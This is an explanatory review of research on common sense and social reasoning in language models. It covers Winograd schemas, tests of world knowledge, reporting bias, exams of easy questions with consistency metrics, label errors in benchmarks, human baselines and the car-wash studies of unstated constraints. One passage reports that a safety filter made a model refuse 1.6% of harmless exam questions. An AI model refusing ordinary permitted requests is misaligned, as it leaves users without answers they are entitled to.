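# Common sense and social reasoning in language models, and human oversight of consequential tasks

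## What are common sense and social reasoning, and why might fluent text lack them?

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, causes, places and people that speakers assume and rarely state. Social reasoning means working out what others believe, want and feel, and what behaviour a situation calls for. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to give machines common sense since the 1950s. Language models, the systems they now study most, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text of their own. These models write fluently and do well on hard professional and scientific exams. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, calls their abilities "jagged", because the same system can excel on a difficult test and fail at a basic task.

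Common sense includes knowing that if a sack of potatoes sits on top of a bag of flour, anyone who wants the flour has to move the potatoes first, and that a spectator can't see the stage if a pillar is in the way. Social reasoning includes inferring that if Bob pays for Charlie's college education and Charlie later acts as though it never happened, Bob is hurt and Charlie is ungrateful. It also includes recognizing that if a mother at a party tries frantically to stop her daughter from barking, the daughter is behaving strangely, but if the daughter were only chatting, the mother would be. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues discuss test sentences describing all four situations in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). They point out that the example about Charlie might not work so well in a country where college is nearly free, so some of this knowledge is specific to a culture.

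The two social examples require different kinds of reasoning. The reader infers feelings in the Bob and Charlie example, which takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The reader applies a social norm in the barking daughter example, a shared expectation about which behaviour is appropriate in a situation. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) make the same distinction within what they call implicit social reasoning in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*.

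### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network a stretch of text, and it computes a probability for each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

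Suppose a text reads "she put the ice cream back in the". To give "freezer" a high probability as the next word, a language model's weights must encode something about ice cream and cold, or at least about which words tend to appear near "ice cream". Training on next-word prediction rewards either one, and most of the dispute about common sense in language models is about which of the two it produces.

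Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but has not been specifically trained to answer questions. In post-training, developers may train it further on selected examples of the output they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can depend on people's ratings or, for tasks such as mathematics and computer code, on whether the answer is verifiably correct. Programs can seldom check answers that call for everyday judgement, so developers probably have to rely more on people's ratings for these. Song and colleagues cite evidence that training on ratings can amplify the raters' own biases.

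Developers train models with a reasoning mode to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer, and let them spend more computation on each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and stays dry until it drowns. Without reasoning, a model answered "a sugar cube" and explained away the colour by saying that sugar looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model took the clues one by one, tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against them, and preferred the coffee beans. The extra steps give the model a chance to discard a first answer that only sounds right. The gains are clearest in mathematics and logic puzzles, where each step can be verified. Chains of thought can also be irrelevant or repetitive.

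### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In a 1959 paper, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, set out the aim of giving machines common sense. He proposed a program that would store facts as sentences of formal logic and deduce from them what to do. In his example, a person sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport and has a car at home. The program should conclude that the person must walk to the car and then drive. This approach proved difficult because somebody had to write down every relevant fact, and everyday life involves a great many of them.

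Researchers use benchmarks to measure progress towards such a goal and to compare systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers and a rule for scoring them. A score means little unless it is compared with the score expected from guessing and with the human baseline, which is the score people get on the same questions under stated conditions.

Around 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a benchmark for common sense that took its name from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, presented it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In its best-known item, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the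 suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, and trophies and suitcases can both be large or small, so a reader has to work out what "it" means by knowing that a thing fails to fit when it is too big or when its container is too small.

The examiner picks one of the two versions at random, so any strategy that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, succeeds on one version and fails on the other, and scores 50% over many items. People score around 95%. The rules also exclude sentences that word association alone would solve, such as one in which a racecar passes a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. Sentences that meet every rule and still sound natural are hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has fewer than 300.

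Machines made little progress for some years. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. Researchers then began to use large pre-trained language models, with some further training on similar sentences. Accuracy on 273 of the standard items reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

By then hardly anyone took the result as proof of common sense. In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that the challenge would lead engineers to devise clever tricks for one narrow kind of ambiguity without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's designers, concede that the critics were right. Some of the items were flawed. One analysis found that word association could solve 37 of the 273. In one of these, a tree crashes through a roof and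 the speaker must get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" is enough to pick out the roof, since people repair roofs and remove trees. A team led by Yanai Elazar attributed the high scores to lax scoring, leftover clues in the data and leakage from the huge training texts. When they corrected for these, scores dropped significantly.

Rewording the questions gave similar results. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) changed small features of the sentences, such as number or gender, and found that the changes affected models much more than people. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a doctoral thesis on pronoun tests, Porada (2025) found that models scored well on the standard benchmarks but often failed after slight changes of context that a person would be expected to handle. Porada also found that different benchmarks rank the same models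 differently, which makes it hard to say what any one of them measures. I don't think these findings prove that the models understood nothing, since partial knowledge would also produce inconsistent scores.

### Knowledge of the world, or knowledge of which words go together

A model could succeed on such a test because training has shaped its weights to capture how trophies, suitcases and people behave. It could also succeed because its weights record in great detail which words occur together, and that record is enough to answer most questions.

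Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much the second explanation can account for. Other researchers had shown that a simple statistical decoder could recover a place's rough latitude and longitude from the internal activity of the language model Llama-2 when given the place's name, which they took as evidence of something like a world model. Barenholtz ran the same decoder on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. These embeddings ignore word order and context, yet they still accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. Part of the reason is that the names of eastern places sit closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and those of western places sit closer to the names of American universities.

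The method also worked for emotions. Each story was about one of twelve emotions and was written without naming it. Using embeddings, the method matched the story to the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

Llama-2 did considerably better on the map, at about 87%. Embeddings built for particular Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 79%, but their typical error was about 2,450 kilometres, compared with 760 for Llama-2. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding cannot establish that a language model has a model of the world until researchers have subtracted what word co-occurrence alone provides, but does not conclude that language models lack one.

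Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, tried to do that subtraction through the design of the questions. Each item combines two contexts with two target sentences. For example, the contexts might be "the lamp is to the left of the book" and "the lamp is to the right of the book", with the targets "the book is to the right of the lamp" and "the book is to the left of the lamp". The first target makes sense only after the first context, and the second only after the second. Since every sentence appears in one sensible combination and one senseless one, a model gains nothing from a general preference for common sentences. A model that tended to repeat the word "left" would choose the wrong match.

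The dataset holds 4,374 such items in 11 areas of knowledge. The researchers tested 20 models with downloadable weights and collected 12,480 human judgements for comparison. All the models did worse than people. According to *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, they scored highest on social interactions and social properties and lowest on physical and spatial relations. One plausible reason is that people write much more about helping and deceiving than about where objects are relative to each other. The models' accuracy also varied with the length of the items and the frequency of their words, which had little or no effect on people's accuracy. This suggests that the models rely partly on wording. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier and the researchers tested no closed commercial system, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

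*Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) found that every model tested gave plausible sentences a higher probability than nearly identical implausible ones in every case. When an added context made an odd sentence reasonable, performance varied with the model and the kind of context. An unusual main character raised the probability of the odd sentence more often than an unrealistic setting did. These results suggest that the models knew what usually happens more reliably than they could infer what follows in unusual circumstances.

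### What writers leave out

One argument against learning common sense from text is that writers leave out what is too obvious to mention. The phrase "people murder" is more likely in text than "people breathe", an effect linguists call reporting bias. A system that treated the frequency of words as the frequency of events would rate murder as more common than breathing. Colours are affected too, since people have more reason to remark on a green banana than on a yellow one. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) drew the strong conclusion that models trained only on text are inherently limited for this reason. Song and colleagues report a related argument that people acquire basic cognitive skills by acting in a physical and social world, while a language model learns passively from text and gets no feedback from such a world.

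Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for the effect in models that learn from images and captions. People who post a photograph write "at the game today!" and leave out the 37 people standing behind a field. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of captions in one huge collection actually described where things were in relation to each other, while 3.2% contained the word "black". On tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and time, the open models scored an average of 54 percentage points below people. Larger models and more data of the same kind did not close the gap.

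However, much of what people leave unstated still leaves traces in what they write. Few authors mention that people breathe, but many describe someone who drowns, chokes or holds their breath, and a model that predicts those passages well has to capture the connection somehow. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models amplified reporting bias, but this one found that very large text-only models overcame at least some forms of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that models get past reporting bias to some extent but still reflect the biases of their training text. It also notes that blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals match the inadequate colour information in what sighted people say,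 so depending on other people's words can leave the same gap in human knowledge.

Reasoning may recover more, because a model can work out an unstated fact from several stated ones, as the riddle's clues led to coffee beans. But it can do so only if its training included those stated facts and it applies them to the question.

The disagreement is therefore about how much of a given kind of knowledge text conveys indirectly. Text contains many clues about breathing and the colour of bananas, but seems to contain few about the position of objects in photographs. The evidence for that scarcity concerns captions, however, and Kamath and colleagues believe that large collections of common-sense statements overcame the older gap in text. They took a similar approach to images, carefully instructing annotators to mention what people normally omit, and models improved after training on the results.

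## How often do current models fail questions that people find easy?

The best language models of late 2026 get about 2% of questions that people find easy wrong on one try, and the weakest of 18 recent models gets 31% wrong. These figures come from an exam that includes only questions that at least one slightly older model had failed. The rate in ordinary use is unknown but probably lower, since most tests of this kind are made up of questions that somebody expected models to fail.

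### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on the 544 prompts (questions or instructions for a model) in *Humanity's First Exam*, which they released in November 2026. More than half of the prompts (316) come with a picture. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

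The researchers started with elementary errors that people had shared on social media after new models came out, sorted them into 23 narrow skills, and wrote new prompts for each skill. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the prompt was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that it would look absurd for a leading model to fail it.

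The researchers then wrote four variants of each original prompt by renaming people, reordering clauses or changing the details of a picture. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it, which gave 315 families of prompts. Four people then tried each original prompt. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original, and another 115 after an audit for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. Finally, they cut one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four prompts.

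This filter makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions, though perhaps by less than a reader would expect. The five models included a small, cheap one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and one mistake by that model was enough for a prompt to be included, so many of the prompts were probably never hard for the strongest models. Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 were released after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so nobody could have chosen prompts to target those models' weaknesses.

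### From one correct answer to sixteen

Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or other tools. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the answers with the reference answers. Most benchmarks report only the share of correct answers, but a person who relies on a model also needs to know whether it will be right every time.

Suppose a model gives n answers to a prompt and c of them are correct. Someone draws k of the n answers at random. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all of them are. If C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, then:

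pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, the single-try accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Take a model that gets 5 of its 6 answers right. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 0.83. There are 15 ways to choose four answers out of six, and only 5 of them avoid the wrong answer, so its pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. Its pass@4 is 1, because any four of the six answers include at least three correct ones. (Raising 0.83 to the fourth power would give 0.48 instead of 0.33. That shortcut overstates consistency on average when the 0.83 itself comes from only a few answers.)

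The family versions combine the four prompts:

family pass@k = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄), where p₁ to p₄ are the four values of pass@k

family pass^k = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄, where q₁ to q₄ are the four values of pass^k

Family pass^4 is the probability that a model answers four very similar questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. If the model gets one of six answers wrong on a single question, the family's score falls to 0.33, even if all its answers to the other three questions are correct. Family pass@4 requires only one correct answer among the 16.

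The table gives results for seven of the models at their highest reasoning settings. The last column, calculated from the first, gives the chance of 16 correct answers if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | One answer correct (pass@1) | Four out of four correct (pass^4) | All 16 correct (family pass^4) | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
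| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right far more often than it would have if its errors were independent, because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Its pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so it answered almost every prompt either correctly all six times or wrongly all six times. The scores imply that about 11 of the 544 prompts produced about 90% of its wrong answers. Those 11 prompts can make at most 11 of the 136 families fail, or 8%. The same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered the family score by about 30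 points.

GPT-6.2 Astra usually repeats a mistake when asked the same question again, so asking twice is an unreliable way to check its answers. Other models are more erratic. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model never got right, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Asking a different model may not help much either. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three prompts together produced only 11 wrong answers.

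Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, since family pass@4 is above 99% for each of the top 12. That measure is too lenient to support the conclusion, because a model can get full marks for a family if it always solves one version of a question and always fails another. GPT-6.2 Astra almost never gets about 11 of the prompts right, and it seems fair to say that it lacks the ability to answer those, even if the missing ability is very narrow.

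A safety filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 from answering 1.6% of requests. The exam counts these refusals as failures, which is reasonable for questions about harmless things like coffee mugs. If the refusals and a few cut-off answers counted as correct, the model's family score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%.

Scores have also risen quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that the researchers did not use to choose prompts, got 87.2% on one try and 54.2% on all 16 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra makes about a sixth as many errors.

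### What extra reasoning fixes

Users can set how much intermediate reasoning a model does before it answers. Raising this setting to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5%. Most of that gain came from arithmetic, sorting, spelling and similar tasks, where the score rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On vision tasks, it rose from 66.8% to 69.9%.

The average over the 18 models shows a similar pattern. More reasoning added 28.5 percentage points on prompts with awkward instructions, such as a ban on an ordinary way of answering. It added 13.8 points on common-sense and physical reasoning and 10.7 on implied meaning, but only 1.9 on counting objects. A likely explanation is that when a model has misjudged where an arrow points, writing more about the arrow gives it no new information.

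A small amount of reasoning can be enough to raise a model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 18 points when its average reasoning grew from 14 tokens (fragments of words) to 204, about the length of a long paragraph. But Gemini 4 Neon's score did not improve, even though it wrote more than ten times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest.

### Most of the errors involve pictures

The researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception, and a second model given the same task attributed 72%. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Many were near misses, such as a count off by one. The nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of families without pictures, compared with 64% to 89% of families with them.

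*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), another test from November 2026, makes the visual weakness look far worse. It collected 2,876 questions about images, each of which all three human testers had answered correctly. A model solved a question if it got at least one of three tries right. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of all the questions and 27.5% of the counting questions. Four leading models all read the misspelled word "cirto" in a comic-book speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout". When asked to count the rings that matched a given colour in another picture, the models gave answers from 16 to 171. The right answer was 106.

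The same GPT-6 Astra got 96.8% on one try in *Humanity's First Exam*. Much of the difference must come from the choice of questions. Su and colleagues removed the items that models had already mastered, and they say that their scores do not estimate how often models make errors in everyday use. Their annotators could also zoom in on the original images, while some of the models received resized ones. Some tasks, such as counting 106 coloured rings, are simple but slow for people. The result is good evidence that current models have serious blind spots in vision, but we can't infer much from it about how often users will run into them. It also doesn't cover Google's and Anthropic's models or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

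*Humanity's First Exam* provides little evidence about common sense. It has only four families (16 prompts) on common-sense and physical reasoning and three (12 prompts) on implied meaning, such as sarcasm or hints. No category covers what another person believes or which behaviour a situation calls for. The broader group of reasoning and language tasks has 18 families. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 88.9% on this group, equivalent to failing two families, with a margin of error from 72% to 100%.

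In 8% of the wrong answers, the model made an error that bears on common sense. It either solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. This fits older evidence that unusual circumstances cause models to make mistakes.

### Common sense in text

SimpleBench is a set of text-only multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, along with some trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, there are 213 questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. Each model answers every question five times, with instructions to pick the most realistic answer, and its score is the average.

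When SimpleBench appeared in 2024, people scored 83.7% and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025, and Claude Fable later reached 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) page, kept by a web browser company, lists the leading scores as of 8 September 2026: 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The top two are above the human score, so the project's claim that everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" the best models is out of date.

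The leading models have matched the human score of 83.7%, but their lead of three points is too small to show that they are ahead of people. The human score comes from only nine native English speakers, who answered 25 questions each, 225 answers in all. Chance alone gives that score a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and differences between the nine people would widen it.

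In *BrainBench*, published in March, Tang (2026) tried to sort common-sense failures by type. The test has 100 questions in 20 categories of five. In one question, the user's internet connection is down, and the model must choose between searching online for help and phoning the provider. In another, similar to the widely shared question about walking to a car wash, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model must choose between walking and sailing there. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The models averaged only 40% on the category that includes the boat question, and did equally badly on questions about what someone can see from a given position.

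Those numbers are striking because Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people. But nobody tested people on the questions under controlled conditions, so the comparison relies on an assumption about how well they would do. The description of the method is also inconsistent with the totals. Each model reportedly answered every question ten times, but a total of 300 answers per model implies three.

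Extended reasoning improved scores by about 3 points overall, but it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on social intent by 33 points and lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics by 27. Tang takes the drops as a sign of overthinking, in which further reasoning leads a model to abandon a correct first answer. That may happen, but each category has only 15 answers, three to each of five questions, so the changes amount to five answers and four answers, respectively.

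The overall score is probably out of date too. Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several newer models since, and some now score as well as people on SimpleBench, which has similar trick questions. The translation results are more likely to hold for newer models. Accuracy fell by only 2.6 points on average when the models answered the same questions in Chinese, so the failures don't seem to depend on English phrasing.

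### Faulty questions

A model can also be marked wrong because of an error in the test. In one popular set of arithmetic problems, a question states that there are 14 bags of cookies, then asks how many bags there are. The official answer is 2, so a model that answers 14 loses a mark.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 older benchmarks for mistakes. They gave every question to several models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong labels and threw out ambiguous or contradictory questions, including 26 of the 300 primary-school maths problems sampled from GSM8K, a well-known benchmark. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. Some flaws may remain, since the method can't detect a bad question if every model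 gives the expected answer.

The cleaning showed that faulty questions accounted for about three-quarters of the models' apparent mistakes on the set that includes the cookies, about half on GSM8K, and only 10% on the Winograd sentences. The average model still missed 15 of the 195 cleaned Winograd items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed 22. In one item, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Several leading models of the time answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

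Label errors can make models look worse than they are, and they can also give developers a reason to ignore the models' real mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues argue that once models reach 90% or 95% on a benchmark, people usually assume that the remaining errors are noise and move on to a harder benchmark instead of pressing for 100%.

The researchers found that some of the genuine failures were systematic. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this error in 20% of similar problems when the right answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors.

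All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better on most of the arithmetic tests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 answers right in 98% of the families that test maths and symbol handling. Cleaning the questions still matters, though. The audit for that exam removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human check, nearly half.

### How well do people do?

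People also get some of these easy questions wrong. Four people tried each of the 315 original candidate prompts for *Humanity's First Exam*, working with pen and paper and without calculators or search. They usually took a minute or two per prompt and got 80.3% right overall. On the 136 prompts that made it into the exam, they got 90.8% right. That figure is higher partly because the researchers had already dropped every prompt that fewer than three of the four people solved, so no remaining prompt could score below 75%.

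Twelve of the 18 models scored above 90.8% on a single try. The comparison with people is inexact because people saw only the original prompts while the models also answered variants, but the models found the originals and variants about equally hard. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 human errors to the person and 4 to the question. One question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people named a real treaty.

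Nobody has tested people on 16 answers in a row. A person with an independent 9.2% chance of error on each answer would get all 16 right about 21% of the time. This estimate is rough, because people's errors may cluster too. Still, the exam gives no reason to think that an ordinary person without tools would be more consistent than GPT-6.2 Astra.

People did best on pictures (84%) and worst on maths and symbol handling (76%), while the models did best on maths and worst on pictures. Across 19 of the narrower skills, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the skills that people found easier. This is one reason users struggle to guess which questions a model will get wrong.

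The conditions under which people take a test can also change whether they outscore models. In 2024 Dentella and colleagues reported that people scored about 90% on a test of understanding short English statements, much better than language models did. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) gave the same items to 120 new participants in their reanalysis, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*. The half who could see the statement and the question together scored 85.2%, while the half who saw the question only after the statement had disappeared scored 73.0%. GPT-4 scored 81% and the newer o1 scored 100%.

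Goldberg and colleagues also object to the questions. One item states that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, and the reader has to say whether, in this context, anybody kissed Mary. The required answer is no. But people who kiss someone often get a kiss back, and 40% of the items involved similarly reciprocal actions, such as hugging and greeting. Both people and the weaker models did worse on these items. Two coders rechecked the models' longer answers and judged that the original study had marked 25% of them too harshly or wrongly.

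The original article had also faulted two older models for misjudging whether certain sentences were grammatical. For instance, linguists accept "Dogs dogs dog dogs" as a sentence, but the participants rated it about 2 out of 7. Their ratings contradicted the official answers on six of the seven sentences. The models' answers had mostly matched the participants' ratings.

The journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), concludes that apparent weaknesses in models may come from the design of the task, the scoring and inflated assumptions about people. The points about scoring and grammar are convincing, but the ban on rereading is more doubtful. The researchers defend it as closer to natural comprehension, since people mostly reread when they have failed to understand. But a language model has the whole statement available while it produces its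 answer, so it is fairer to compare models with the people who could look back. Those people scored 4 points higher than GPT-4 and 15 points lower than o1.

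## Why do models miss facts that nobody states?

In February 2026, a question for chatbots spread across social media: if a user wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? The user has to drive because the car needs to be at the car wash. The person who first posted the question had tried four chat assistants, and all four recommended walking.

The need to bring the car is an unstated constraint, a fact that the question omits but the right answer depends on. Such constraints are common in everyday requests for advice. The nearest pharmacy may not be able to fill a particular prescription, and a cheap copy shop may not be able to certify a document. Later studies suggest that models usually have the knowledge they need, but that it competes with a more conspicuous detail, such as a short distance. Some correct answers also seem to reflect only a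 general preference for the cautious option.

### One question and 53 models

Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service, asked 53 of them the question. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 answered "drive" when asked once. When Opper asked each model ten times, five answered "drive" every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), and 33 never did.

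The models also had to give reasons, and some were odd. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the single try, on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution. It gave the same argument in all ten later tries but chose walking each time.

Opper also had the company Rapidata give 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said "drive". Only seven of the 53 models beat that figure over ten tries. The people chose between two buttons and had little time, so they might do better with more thought. Opper also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells tools for giving models better context and its article recommends them. The counts are still useful, but they concern a single question.

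### How much the constraint counts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined how models weigh the need for the car against the short distance. They began with seven models whose weights anyone can download. With such models, researchers can read off the probability of each possible next word, so they can measure how strongly a model leans towards one answer. Their score was:

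s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that "walk" is more probable than "drive", and a negative score means the reverse. At a score of 2.3, "walk" is about ten times as probable.

The researchers varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. The right answer for the coffee shop depends on the distance, but for the car wash it is always "drive", so a model that treated the constraint as decisive would have a flat curve below zero for the car wash.

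None of the seven models had one. In each, the car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) but was lower by a roughly constant amount. Qwen3-32B, for example, first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The dirty car counted as a reason to drive, but a short distance could outweigh it. Two similar scenarios, about a petrol station and a tyre shop, gave the same pattern.

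One model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Its preference still varied with distance, as the other models' did, but it preferred walking only weakly even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so a shift towards driving of typical size was enough to produce the right answer. In Opper's test, the same model answered "drive" only once in ten tries.

These measurements show which way a model leans before it writes any reasoning. A chain of thought could still correct a bad first lean, so the curves do not show how a model behaves when it can reason first.

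### Five kinds of constraint

To see how widely the problem occurs, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts covering five kinds of constraint, and gave it to 14 models. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the 142 basic questions in which a constraint applied.

| Constraint | What the question leaves out | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | An object has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
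| Capability | The chosen means cannot do the job | Carrying a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A precondition does not hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| Scope | The place does not offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Procedure | A step or time window is missing | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

Presence was the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Models also did better when the misleading detail was weaker. On 19 scenarios that each came in three versions, average accuracy was 70.0% when the detail was strong (a car wash "literally 50 meters" from the door) and 84.3% when it was weak (a car wash about two miles away). This fits the distance curves.

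The benchmark also included rewritten questions in which the constraint no longer applied, and accuracy on these was lower, at 73.9%. But the rewrites often changed much more than the constraint. On average the two versions differed in length by ten words, so the drop could have had other causes.

### One hundred matched pairs

A paired test uses two nearly identical questions, but a constraint applies in only one of them. For example, someone going to a nearby car wash to get their car washed needs to drive, while someone going there to buy a gift card should walk. A model that always answers "drive" gets the first question right and the second wrong. The Winograd sentences about the trophy and the suitcase used the same idea.

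Li and colleagues built a new set of 100 such pairs. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, because a person can carry a lamp. Claude drafted the texts, and people decided which to keep. Five raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios and could answer "both", "depends" or "neither". For a scenario to be kept, at least four of the five raters generally had to agree on the right action, and two auditors had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. The two versions in each final pair differ in length by an average of a quarter of a word.

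Ten models then answered each question seven times. Let pA be the probability that a model chooses the cautious option (such as driving) when the constraint applies, and pR the probability that it chooses the same option when the constraint is absent. The researchers define selectivity as the difference between the two:

S = pA − pR

Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy on the two halves of the pair:

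balanced accuracy = (pA + (1 − pR)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

GPT-5.4 had a pA of 0.92 and a pR of 0.31, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is 1.61 / 2, or about 80%. It would have scored 92% on a test with only the first half of each pair. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100% on that test, but its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 50%, the same as random guessing.

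Accuracy on the first half of the test, where the constraints are real, overstates a model's overall performance if the model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones. The overstatement is half the difference between the two error rates. GPT-5.4 wrongly applied a constraint 31% of the time and missed one 8% of the time, so its first-half accuracy overstates its performance by about 11 percentage points. All ten models wrongly applied constraints more often than they missed them, so a test with only the first half would have overstated the performance of all ten.

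| | pA | pR | S | Balanced accuracy | pA on presence questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 94% | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 93% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 91% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 91% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 80% | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 71% | 0.28 |

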